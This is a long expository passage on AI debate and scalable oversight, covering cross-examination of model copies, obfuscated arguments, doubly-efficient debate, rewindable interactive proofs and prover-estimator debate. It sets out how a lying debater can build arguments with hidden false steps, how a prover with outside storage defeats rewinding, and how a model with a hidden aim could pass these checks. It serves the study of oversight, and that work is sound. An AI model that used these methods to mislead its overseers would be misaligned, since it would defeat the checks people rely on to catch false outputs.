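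Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that Alice and Bob are copies of one model. A reader of their post objected that if two copies of him raced to solve different puzzles, each would concentrate on its own and learn little about the other's, even if it could see the other's thoughts. Alice and Bob might likewise focus on defending their own answers. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, so that one model would in effect speak for both sides. Barnes also described the debaters to Filan as sharing activations. The judge sees only text during cross-examination, but cross-examination works best if the debaters have access to each other's internals.

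Under this arrangement, Bob's copies need to agree with each other while remaining unpredictable to Alice, who is also a copy of him. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates lose unless they make the same move but can't coordinate in secret. They thought their game had no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies at least one side would want to switch, and that training might therefore be unstable.

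### People standing in for copies

Nobody can restore a person to an earlier state, so the team approximated copies, mainly by backtracking. If Bob answers a question in a way Alice didn't expect, the debaters return to the round the question was about. Bob confirms how he will answer, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to make different moves. When a debate finishes without backtracking, each debater has been able to predict all the answers that mattered, which has the same effect as if both had committed to their answers in advance.

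Backtracking requires good faith from both players, including the one whose job is to deceive. Otherwise, a debater who expected to lose could keep backtracking so that the debate never ended. Bob also has to say honestly how he would have answered before he knew what Alice was planning. Backtracking can therefore show what the rules would achieve if copies worked as intended, but not how a liar would exploit the rules.

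Barnes and colleagues also described an untested version with teams of two. Bob's partner leaves the room while Bob debates. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the situation, his partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the disputed claim and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and guesses which of the two answers came from Bob's partner. Alice's team wins if the guess is right. A reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of convincing the judge would benefit from issuing a challenge. By late 2020 the team described a simpler version, in which the partner just answers in the debater's place. This gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

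The evidence that cross-examination helped is weak. Barnes and colleagues write that it "seems to help in practice" and was promising in several examples, but they don't compare debates with and without it. In August 2020, Barnes advertised for people "very good at argumentation and deception" to play Bob against trained honest debaters. By then the judges had five minutes for the final round. The team accepted judges who got all five questions right on a short critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics question wrong, which selected for careful readers who would still find the puzzles hard. The team reported no win rates in its write-up that December.

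Another group later tested whether debate between people helps at all. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges had not read. Guessing would have given the right answer half the time. The judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer without an opponent. Their confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. The speaker says the experiment covered only one kind of task. The results suggest that having an opponent helps, but they don't show whether questioning earlier copies adds anything.

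### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Barnes had already found a more serious problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. As Bob, she could argue from the Bernoulli principle, which says that faster-flowing water has lower pressure, that one pipe would squirt farther than the other. As Alice, she was fairly sure that this was wrong, because without friction a difference between the pipes would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But she couldn't say which step of Bob's argument was mistaken, and under the rules an argument stands if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. Alice could present the perpetual motion argument instead, but the judge would then have to weigh two large arguments against each other, which the division into rounds was meant to avoid.

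In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often deliberately make an obfuscated argument, which contains a few faulty steps that neither debater can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is too long for anyone to find the faulty steps by checking at random. For an argument to be obfuscated, the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that it deserves less trust than a sound argument of similar length.

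Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. Mathematicians can still tell that it isn't prime, because some tests show this without producing a factor. Alice uses such a test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Bob claims that the number has no prime factors. He picks a number X such that a factor seems about as likely to be below it as above it, then claims separately that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger.

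Alice knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which. If she could reliably choose the correct side each time Bob divided the range again, about a thousand choices would lead her to a factor, and she would have solved a problem that no one else has solved. Bob can reply that Alice's proof also contains a mistake and that he doesn't know where it is, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

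Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. Alice could probably persuade the judge that checking her proof is much easier than factoring the number, so Bob's failure to find a mistake counts against him. They worry more about arguments that look ordinary, and they describe how to construct one. Bob picks a claim related to the answer he has to defend. The claim would probably be true if his answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. It should also be a claim that an honest debater might make, and substantial enough to support his answer. Bob asserts the claim, argues that his answer follows from it, and then defends both the claim and the inference in the same way.

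Formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false conclusion F, Bob chooses a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the conditional is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, the conditional is true, because by convention any conditional that starts from a falsehood counts as true. Bob can support each statement with two more, using new claims that are equally uncertain, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten levels he has 1,024 statements and only one is false, so almost any statement the judge checks will be true.

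Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they gave examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. A judge can't recognize these arguments by length alone, because honest arguments also become long when a debater has to explain everything to a layperson. One honest argument had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. Bob can dispute an honest argument without calling any part false, by saying that a step has a 96% chance of being right where Alice says nearly 100%. If 30 independent steps each had a 96% chance, all of them would be right only about 29% of the time. To side with Alice, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

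The evidence for obfuscated arguments is informal. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in them and was told that this had not been done systematically. Barnes told Filan that the team had written a number of such arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that a practised debater could probably produce them in general. She was pessimistic herself but did not think this should necessarily convince anyone else.

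### Why questioning copies does not find the flaw

Cross-examination helps Alice when she knows enough to use Bob's answer. After his copy defined "between 5 and 10", she could see which claim was false. In an obfuscated argument, Bob can be clear about every step without helping her find the false claim. Alice can ask a hundred copies whether RSA-2048 has a factor below X, and they can all say no. If she asks which of his two claims is false, a copy can say that both are true, and even a copy trying to help wouldn't know which one is false.

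In the prime-counting game from the original debate paper, the opponent wins by always picking a half of the range with a false count. Barnes and colleagues consider a case where both debaters know the correct total but have only a rough estimate for most large ranges. One debater, Bob, claims 8 primes too many and divides the excess evenly between the two halves. Each half's count is then about 4 too high, an error too small to detect given the uncertainty of the estimates. He does the same at every later division.

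Alice has to guess which half to pursue at each division. Suppose it takes twenty divisions to reach ranges small enough to count. There are then about a million ranges, at most eight of which need to contain an error, so a guessed path leads to an error less than once in 100,000 debates. Even if cross-examination works perfectly and Bob's copies commit him to one fixed count for every range, Alice still doesn't know which of the million counts to check.

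Another rule has the same problem. By late 2020, debaters gave up a small part of their score to choose which part of an argument the next round would examine. The rule was meant to reward debaters who knew where the mistakes were. An honest debater who knew where a flaw was could give up points several times, reach the flaw and win back more than she had lost, while a liar attacking a sound argument would keep losing points and find nothing. Against an obfuscated argument, Alice is in the liar's position. She gives up points to look for a flaw that exists, but she will probably run out of rounds before she finds it.

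Reading Bob's activations might reveal that he doesn't believe his conclusion, which would give the judge a reason to distrust the argument as a whole. It couldn't show which step is faulty, because Bob considers each step likely to be true. It also wouldn't help if Bob had built the argument without knowing whether its conclusion was true, which the recipe allows.

One reader suggested that Alice could start a debate about whether Bob's argument was obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but expected Alice's reasons to be hard to defend because they might rest on a physicist's sense of which approaches get messy. Barnes and Christiano saw this as a general problem, since an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes that confidence in steps a layperson can verify.

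Another reader proposed having both debaters write out their full arguments beforehand, so that each could look for contradictions and unsupported statements in the other's. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she imagined debates running in practice. But it works only for arguments short enough to write out in full, and the original hope was that debate could settle questions whose arguments were far too long for that.

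## Proofs about questioning copies and rewinding a model

When debaters have unlimited computing power, questioning copies (cross-examination) lets a judge settle questions whose full arguments nobody could ever write out. Irving and colleagues showed that ordinary debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extends this to a class called NEXP. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) credits this result to Barnes and Christiano. In a NEXP problem, a yes answer has a proof that a computer could check by reading all of it, though the proof may be exponentially long. NEXP includes everything in PSPACE, and most computer scientists think it is larger.

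Alice claims that she can colour an imaginary map of 2¹⁰⁰ countries with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A short rule determines which countries share a border. Alice's full proof would be a list of 2¹⁰⁰ colours. In an ordinary debate, Bob could name a border where he thinks her colouring fails, and the judge could ask her for the colours on either side. If she had no valid colouring, she would make up two different colours after hearing the question.

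With cross-examination, the judge asks one copy of Alice for the colour of the first country and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows what the judge asked the other. If copies always give the same answer to the same question, their answers form a single colouring that Alice can't adjust. If no valid colouring exists, hers has at least one border with the same colour on both sides, and Bob wins by naming it.

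We can infer little about real debaters from this, because Alice would need to give a consistent colour for any of about 10³⁰ countries, and Bob would have to find one bad border among them. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks training schemes by the complexity classes they reach. By his definition, a scheme reaches a class if a person with limited time could follow some strategy under which a perfectly trained model would always answer correctly. The person need not be able to verify the answer. Two of his schemes, one a version of market making, reach every problem that a computer could solve, however long it took, so a high rank does not predict what a trained model could do.

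A reader of Hubinger's post objected that nobody can build a machine that plays these perfect strategies, so arguments about perfect play don't establish that a trained model is safe. Another reader thought it was still useful to know what would happen under perfect play, but doubted that complexity classes describe people well. A class describes how the work grows as problems get larger, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small puzzle from a hard class but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that counts as easy.

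Limits on computing power may also favour the liar, as obfuscated arguments do. A theorem that assumes both debaters have unlimited power can't show this, because an unlimited opponent would find the flaw in the liar's argument.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Some older theorems need no second debater. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weak verifier, and the best-known result in the field is that one prover is enough for every problem in PSPACE. The proof turns each step of a computation into algebraic equations, which the verifier checks at random points. The verifier therefore has to know the exact rule behind every step, and nobody can write down such a rule for whether a person would find a contract clause misleading.

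Researchers therefore model human judgment as an oracle, which the verifier can query but not inspect. An oracle can also stand for a web search or a sensor reading. A proof relativizes if it holds for every oracle. The one-prover theorem for PSPACE does not relativize because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, it becomes false once the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

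The original debate theorem does relativize. The opponent narrows the dispute to one step, and if that step depends on a human judgment, the verifier can ask a person. Debate therefore relies on competition between debaters instead of the algebra, but it needs one debater who argues honestly.

### Checking one step in a million

Brown-Cohen and colleagues kept the two debaters but limited the work the honest one has to do. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice claims an answer is right and Bob disputes it, and either may be the liar. The honest debater must be able to win using computation that grows only moderately with the size of the question, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The verifier must do far less work than either debater and consult the oracle only a few times.

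The definition has two guarantees. Completeness requires that if the claim is true and Alice plays honestly, the verifier accepts it with probability above one half, whatever Bob does. Soundness requires that if the claim is false and Bob plays honestly, the verifier accepts it with probability below one half, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict strengthens both guarantees.

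Under their definition of cross-examination, the debaters and the verifier can all question independent copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. Developers can make such a copy by running the same model with earlier messages removed from its context. The verifier may also read selected parts of a debate instead of all of it.

Theorem 5.3 applies to any question that a known procedure can answer in T steps, some of which may be queries to the oracle. Alice writes out the whole computation. Bob names one step he says is wrong and the earlier entries it depends on. The verifier reads only those entries, checks that step, and decides the debate on the result. Each debater's work grows in proportion to T log T and the verifier's in proportion to l log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The verifier makes a constant number of oracle queries, regardless of T.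 If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins.

Suppose a travel company has to process a million refund claims after a cancelled season. The procedure is to judge whether a reasonable person would accept each claim under the company's policy and, if so, add the amount to a running total. Alice writes a million lines and gets a total of £41,200,000. Bob follows the same procedure and gets £41,199,640. He compares the two lists and finds they first differ at line 612,408, where Alice accepted a £360 claim that he thinks a reasonable person would reject.

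The verifier reads the previous total, the disputed claim and Alice's entry, and asks a person whether the claim is valid. That single answer decides the debate. Bob's objection is short because 20 binary digits can number a million lines. If Alice's total is false, at least one of her lines must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the work once himself. If all her lines are correct, Bob loses whichever line he names.

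The written list makes it unnecessary to question a copy in this protocol, because Alice can't change line 612,408 after she hears the objection. The protocol saves work by letting the verifier skip the other 999,999 lines.

In ordinary debate, the verifier has to read everything the debaters produce, so Alice can't submit the full list. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, using the same halving as in the prime-counting game. Alice gives the state of the computation at the midpoint, Bob picks the half he disputes, and after about 20 rounds a single step is left. But in each round Alice has to show everything the procedure has stored in memory at that point. The verifier has little to read if the memory holds only a running total, but would have to read about 200,000 entries in all if it held 10,000.

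The theorem avoids obfuscated arguments by requiring Alice to follow a procedure that everyone knows and whose every step Bob can carry out, so she can't pick claims that neither side can evaluate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems apply only to computations that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript, and they leave open whether a similar guarantee exists for anything harder.

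The proofs allow the model to devise the procedure. A researcher could ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students and have Alice propose a plan for reviewing the studies, justify each part of it and then carry it out. Bob can object to a step in either the justification or the review. People must still be able to check the full justification, given enough time.

Both debaters also have to predict accurately what a person would say. In training, they rely on what they already know about human judgment. Only the verifier's queries go to real people, so developers need very few human answers per debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the models' abilities. If Bob wrongly predicts that a person would reject claim 612,408, he loses even if another of Alice's claims is false.

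### When people's answers vary

People may disagree about the answer to a question, and one person may answer it differently on different days. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider an oracle that answers yes with some probability. In the caffeine review, Alice might have to state the probability, say 75%, that a person would say a study contains a clear methodological flaw.

To continue, the debaters have to draw an answer at random with that probability, and neither should be able to rig the draw. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. They add the numbers and keep only the fractional part of the sum. If it is at most 0.75, the computation continues as if the study had a flaw. Neither copy sees the other's number, so the result is random as long as one of them picks at random. Without copies, a debater who heard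 the opponent's number first could choose the result.

Bob may stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The verifier then asks many people that step's question and compares the share who say yes with the probability Alice stated. If Bob never stops the debate, the verifier accepts the computation's answer.

Alice might still misstate each probability by an amount too small to detect. An error of one in a million at each of a million steps could add up to a large change in the final result. To limit this, the theorem requires the computation to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which bounds how strongly the output can depend on the oracle. For a constant K, it requires that

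|P(output is yes with oracle O) − P(output is yes with oracle O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question).

If K is 2 and no probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of a final yes changes by less than two points. A procedure that returns yes only if a million separate judgments all come out yes can have a K as large as the number of steps.

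Under this condition, Theorem 6.2 guarantees that the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, provided the debater on the correct side plays honestly. The verifier's oracle queries grow in proportion to K², so the theorem saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million steps.

The printed constants make the saving much harder to reach. With K equal to 1, the protocol must measure the disputed probability so precisely that the verifier draws about 20 million human answers for a single step. Running the whole million-step computation would take at most a million answers. Although the number of queries is constant, with the printed constants the protocol would begin to save human answers only for computations with tens of millions of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified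 a version of the theorem in Lean, a program for checking proofs, and advise readers to trust the constants in that version if in doubt.

Both theorems show that an honest strategy exists and that it does better than lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to justify training by self-play, since the debater with the correct answer can expect the larger reward. They don't prove that training would find the honest strategy.

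### Proofs without an honest opponent

A false claim fails only if Bob plays honestly. Chen and colleagues consider this the most worrying assumption in debate, along with the assumptions that the two models are equally capable and have the right incentives to argue. They therefore asked whether a verifier could use just one untrusted model while still relying on an oracle.

No such method works for every computation. Suppose the output is whether the number of yes answers to a million questions is odd or even. Changing any one answer reverses the output, so the verifier would have to check all million. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that efficient one-prover proofs are impossible for arbitrary computations with an oracle, and they look for kinds of computation to which this result doesn't apply.

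Chen and colleagues' main case is robust computation. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A prover defending a false output then has to falsify more than that fraction, and a verifier who checks answers at random will probably find a false one. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes, and an output that a few mistakes could overturn isn't very meaningful. Developers might also create robustness by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

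Random checks work only if the prover can't change its answers once it knows which ones the verifier will check. In one of Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first compresses its full list of oracle questions and answers into a short cryptographic fingerprint. It then proves that a list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed output. The verifier then picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them with evidence that they belong to the fingerprinted list. The verifier asks the oracle the same questions and compares the answers. For a computation that is 10% robust, one run uses 20 random checks. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions and covers only cheating provers with limited computing power.

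Chen and colleagues also give protocols for robust computations that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work then grows with the size or depth of the computation. If a low-degree polynomial can represent the oracle, the verifier needs only one query and the computation doesn't have to be robust. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking one random point is enough to expose a false list of answers. A database can be converted into this form, but human judgment probably can't, because the random point usually wouldn't correspond to a meaningful question that a person could answer.

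### Rewinding before each question

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) replace the fingerprint with developers' ability to restore their own models to a saved state before each question. They call the resulting protocol a rewindable interactive proof. Barnes and colleagues' method of questioning earlier copies relies on the same ability, but it needs an opponent who knows what to ask, whereas the verifier in a rewindable interactive proof picks questions at random.

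Suppose a computation sends the oracle 1,000 questions and outputs yes if more than half of the answers are yes. Only 400 answers are yes, but the prover claims that the output is yes.

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every oracle answer and intermediate result. It encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records turn into strings that differ in many places. It doesn't send the string, which may be very long. The verifier saves the prover's state at this point.
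2. The verifier checks that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. This takes only a few symbols of the prover's strings, because the encoding makes even one wrong calculation show up widely. Before reading each symbol, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after it settled on the string in question.
3. The verifier picks some of the 1,000 questions at random, recovers the recorded answers with the prover's help, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

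To make the total a majority, the prover has to record at least 501 yes answers, and at least 101 of these are false. It would benefit from giving the false answers in step 2 and the true ones in step 3. If it remembered the earlier questions, it could adapt each reply to what it had already said. After a rewind, its reply depends only on the restored state and the current question, so it can do no better than a prover who wrote the whole string down beforehand.

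If more than 10% of the recorded answers are false, each random check has less than a 90% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that thirty checks miss every false answer is at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Forty-four checks bring this below 1%. These numbers depend only on the fraction of false answers, so they are the same for a billion oracle questions as for a thousand.

Guan and colleagues' main theorem covers any ε-robust computation and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier always accepts a true output from an honest prover, and accepts a false output with probability at most 1/3 in one run. The verifier can restore the prover to its initial state and repeat the proof with new random questions, and each run divides the probability of error by at least three. The number of oracle queries per run is proportional to 1/ε. The verifier must read the description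 of the computation once, but can reuse this work for every later input.

Restoring a model to an earlier state serves much the same purpose as using a second model that can't communicate with the first. Guan and colleagues prove that any proof using several such provers also works with one rewindable prover, with the same probability of error. Converting a rewindable proof to one with two provers makes the guarantee much weaker, because the verifier has to test whether the provers give the same answers and compares them on only one question. Suppose a rewindable proof asks 100 questions and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time. After conversion, the verifier is only guaranteed to catch a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 150.

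### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the resources their protocol needs on the six-pixel digit task from the first debate experiment. They trained a classifier with the same design as the judge in that experiment and used it as the oracle. Given six pixels and a candidate digit, the classifier outputs yes if it would classify the pixels as that digit and no otherwise. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and outputs yes if more than half of the results are yes.

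They ran it on 50 images, with between 256 (2⁸) and about 67 million (2²⁶) oracle questions per image. At the largest sizes, they omitted a few images that had too few distinct sets of pixels. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries at almost every size, and 80 at the largest, which kept the probability of accepting a false output below about one in a trillion. The number of queries hardly changed because the computations stayed about equally robust, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. At 10% robustness, the same rule would require about 270 queries.

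The verifier saved time only when there were millions of questions. With 256 questions, it took almost 7,000 times as long as running the computation directly. It became faster than a direct run at about seven million questions, and at 67 million it took 12% of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run at the largest sizes. Guan and colleagues consider the comparison unfavourable to their method because they had computed the classifier's answers in advance and could look each one up almost instantly. If every query meant running a large model or asking a person, the verifier would start saving time with far fewer questions.

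In a separate test, they took an existing cryptographic proof system for a computation without an oracle and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from accepting a weaker security level. They argue that this is justified because a rewindable prover gets only one attempt at each run, while a prover that works offline can keep trying until an attempt succeeds by chance.

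The digit experiment is weak evidence that the method would work for oversight. Guan and colleagues chose images for which the 256-question computation gave the right digit and was at least 12.5% robust, so the results don't show how often a task meets the condition. They also point out that estimating a majority doesn't require a prover. The verifier could ask the classifier about 76 random sets of pixels and count the answers. Sampling would also work for the 1,000 questions in the example above. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses early answers to choose later questions, but the experiment did neither. The reported runs used honest provers and measured resource use, so the claim that a cheating prover would fail rests on the proof.

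### What the proofs take for granted

Guan and colleagues emphasise that the guarantee fails if a cheating prover has any storage outside the saved state, because rewinding doesn't erase it. A model that can write to a file or message another model could record each question before the rewind, read the record afterwards and fit its next answer to it. The saved state also has to include the source of any randomness in the model's answers, or a restored copy might answer differently. Developers can meet these conditions for a simple text model by controlling everything it reads, but this would be much harder for an agent that browses the web and runs programs for hours. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, although a real model's state takes time to copy and their protocol restores it before every query.

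Requiring robustness excludes some of the tasks that motivated this research. Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a long contract in which every passage has to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A procedure that approves a contract only if a person approves every passage isn't robust at all, since one false answer can hide the only bad passage.

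Asking more people doesn't solve this. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and the procedure asks eleven people about each, taking the majority answer. This protects against errors scattered across the contract, but a prover can hide one bad passage by falsifying six of the eleven answers about it. The verifier would have to check about 4,300 of the 11,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding one of the six, whereas one person could check every passage once with 1,000 judgments.

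Obfuscated arguments are difficult for the same reason. In Barnes and Christiano's construction, an argument with 1,024 statements may contain only one that is false. A random check of 30 statements would include it about 3% of the time. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the honest opponent, Bob, doesn't need robustness because he can lead the verifier to a single bad line among a million. Developers therefore have to choose between trusting an opponent to find rare errors and limiting themselves to tasks where only widespread errors matter.

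The verifier also has to trust the oracle. Guan and colleagues define it as a function that always gives the same answer to the same question, and the proof shows only that the output follows from those answers. If the digit classifier mistook most views of a 4 for a 9, an honest prover could prove that the output for 9 was yes. Robustness gives some protection against occasional human mistakes, since a few wrong answers don't change the output, but it doesn't help when people share a misconception that affects many answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' random oracle accounts for disagreement between people, but they leave open how to deal with an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

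All these protocols require a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues list this requirement as an open problem because people often want a model to do things they don't know how to do themselves. For example, a company can write a procedure for totaling a million refund claims, but it would struggle to write one for finding a good business strategy, even if the procedure could be too long for anyone to carry out.

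Within these limits, the protocols can catch a false output without detecting a lie. In the passport dispute, suppose the procedure is to look up the current processing time and compare it with the departure date. Bob's answer of two weeks fails whether he is lying or mistaken. If he misleads with a true answer that leaves out the lack of appointments, he passes unless the procedure includes checking for them. The verifier does not learn what Bob believed in any of these cases.

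A model with a hidden aim, such as favouring an airline, can pass all of these proofs by giving correct outputs. If a verifier asked the model whether it had such an aim, they couldn't use any of these protocols to check the reply, because nobody has a procedure, however long, for computing the right answer.

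## Theory of the errors and hidden aims that debate misses

Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest debater from obfuscated arguments, but only because the opponent has to write out every step in a form people could check. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues helps little when a model reaches its answer through short reasoning that people can't follow, and a version they can follow is too long even for the model to write. Debaters would then have to go back to splitting a claim into subclaims and examining only one at each level, which is where obfuscated arguments arise.

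The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the problem of obfuscated arguments with two oracles. One supplies human judgments. The other supplies what the debaters have learned in training and may answer "I don't know". If one debater, Alice, splits a claim into a hundred subclaims that the second oracle can't settle, she can assert all of them, and her opponent, Bob, can't tell which one is false.

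The post suggests that Bob ask fresh copies of Alice questions whose answers he has planted. Suppose Alice asserts that a huge number has no factor in any of a hundred ranges. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a particular range. If the copy says no and Bob can produce the factor, he has shown that Alice claims to know things she doesn't. This works only if the copy can't tell the planted question from a real one, and for some problems, such as the hash puzzles used in cryptocurrencies, planting an answer is as hard as finding one. A reader objected that the copy could just say it didn't know. The reply conceded that the team had no useful way to formalise when such an admission should count against Alice's original claims.

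### Rewarding only a debater who can find the flaw

Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced another approach in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account, revising an earlier preprint to correct an error in its main theorem.

Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is true and then a probability for each subclaim, but he never has to say where the flaw is. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that subclaim, Bob estimates again, and they continue until a subclaim is small enough for a person to judge.

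To settle a bet before the last round, the protocol draws random answers to the new subclaims from Bob's own estimates and works out whether the claim above them would then be true. If p is the probability Bob gave that claim, Alice earns

weight × s × (outcome − p).

Here, s is +1 if she bet "too low", −1 if she bet "too high" and 0 if she didn't bet, and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. In the last round, a person's judgment determines the outcome. Bob loses whatever Alice earns, so he loses if his new estimates contradict his old ones or if his last estimate is wrong.

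Suppose Alice defends a holiday budget of 1,000 lines against Bob. The budget has ten sections of ten pages, with ten lines on each page, and one line contains an error. Both debaters can tell that the total is too low for such a trip, but neither knows where the error is. In an ordinary debate, Bob has to guess the section, the page and the line, so his chance of finding it is 1 in 1,000.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives the whole budget a 0 probability of being correct. He estimates that exactly one section is faulty and that each is equally likely to be faulty, which gives every section a 0.9 chance of being correct. When Alice picks a section, Bob gives each of its pages a 0.99 chance, and when she picks a page, he gives each of its lines a 0.999 chance. His estimates are consistent with each other at every stage, so Alice's bets break even on average until a person checks the line.

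If Alice bets that 0.999 is too low, she gains 0.001 when the line is correct and loses 0.999 when it is wrong. She can't tell which line is wrong, so her average gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0. Betting the other way also averages zero. She would profit only if she could identify a line for which 0.999 was a bad estimate.

She also gives up a payment at the start. The protocol draws true or false using Bob's first probability and pays Alice a small amount if the result matches her answer. Since Bob gave the budget a probability of 0, she gets nothing for defending it and would have been paid for saying it was wrong.

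This works only if Alice doesn't know more than Bob. If she secretly knew the faulty line, she could lead Bob to it and bet that 0.999 was too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore let Bob consult Alice's model and use somewhat more computation than she does. They prove that for any Alice there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell apart from the truth on average. Her average payoff is then limited by how often her original answers are right.

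The proof shows that this Bob exists but doesn't give developers a way to build him, because its procedure for constructing him would need the true answers at every step. The bound on his computation also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. With ten subclaims, the factor is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Because Bob has to adapt to a particular Alice, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times in training for every update to Alice.

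### Arguments that depend on every step

An honest Alice can do badly under the same rules. Suppose all 1,000 lines are correct, and Bob lies by giving the same estimates as before. Alice bets "too low" each time, breaks even until the last round, and then earns only 0.001 when a person confirms the line.

Whether Bob gains from this lie depends on the weights. The last round has a weight of 1, and each earlier round has the next round's weight divided by ρ, a number the developers choose. With d levels of splitting, the payment at the start is 1/ρ^(d+1). If ρ is 4 and d is 3, it is 1/256, or about 0.0039. Bob would have to pay that amount if he were honest, but he pays only 0.001 by lying.

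The theorem excludes such cases with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. The budget is not 4-stable. If each of its ten sections has a 10% chance of being wrong and exactly one is always wrong, the budget is wrong every time, so ρ has to be at least 10. Setting ρ to 10 would make honesty Bob's best strategy again, but training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to produce a useful signal, which is no better than guessing.

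Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be overturned to change the conclusion. This makes the claim 4-stable, however many studies there are. With 99 studies at each of three levels, guessing would find a single hidden flaw once in about 970,000 debates, while the stable argument needs on the order of 64. (Under their bound on Bob's computation, though, nobody could run a debate with 99 subclaims per round.)

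Stability affects how useful the protocol is, but not its protection against false answers. If Alice can support a true answer only with a fragile argument, the protocol rejects the answer because it can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. This is a serious restriction for contracts and mathematical proofs. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking debaters for proofs that a computer can check.

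Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim in her argument. If this condition and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly once neither debater can gain much by changing strategy. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels requires each condition to fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't rule out a wrong verdict on any particular one.

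### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes the last of these limits. Alice again splits her claim, but she also has to say which subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or continue with a randomly chosen subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding one of those by picking from the 66 at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim could be enough to remove the majority, and Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

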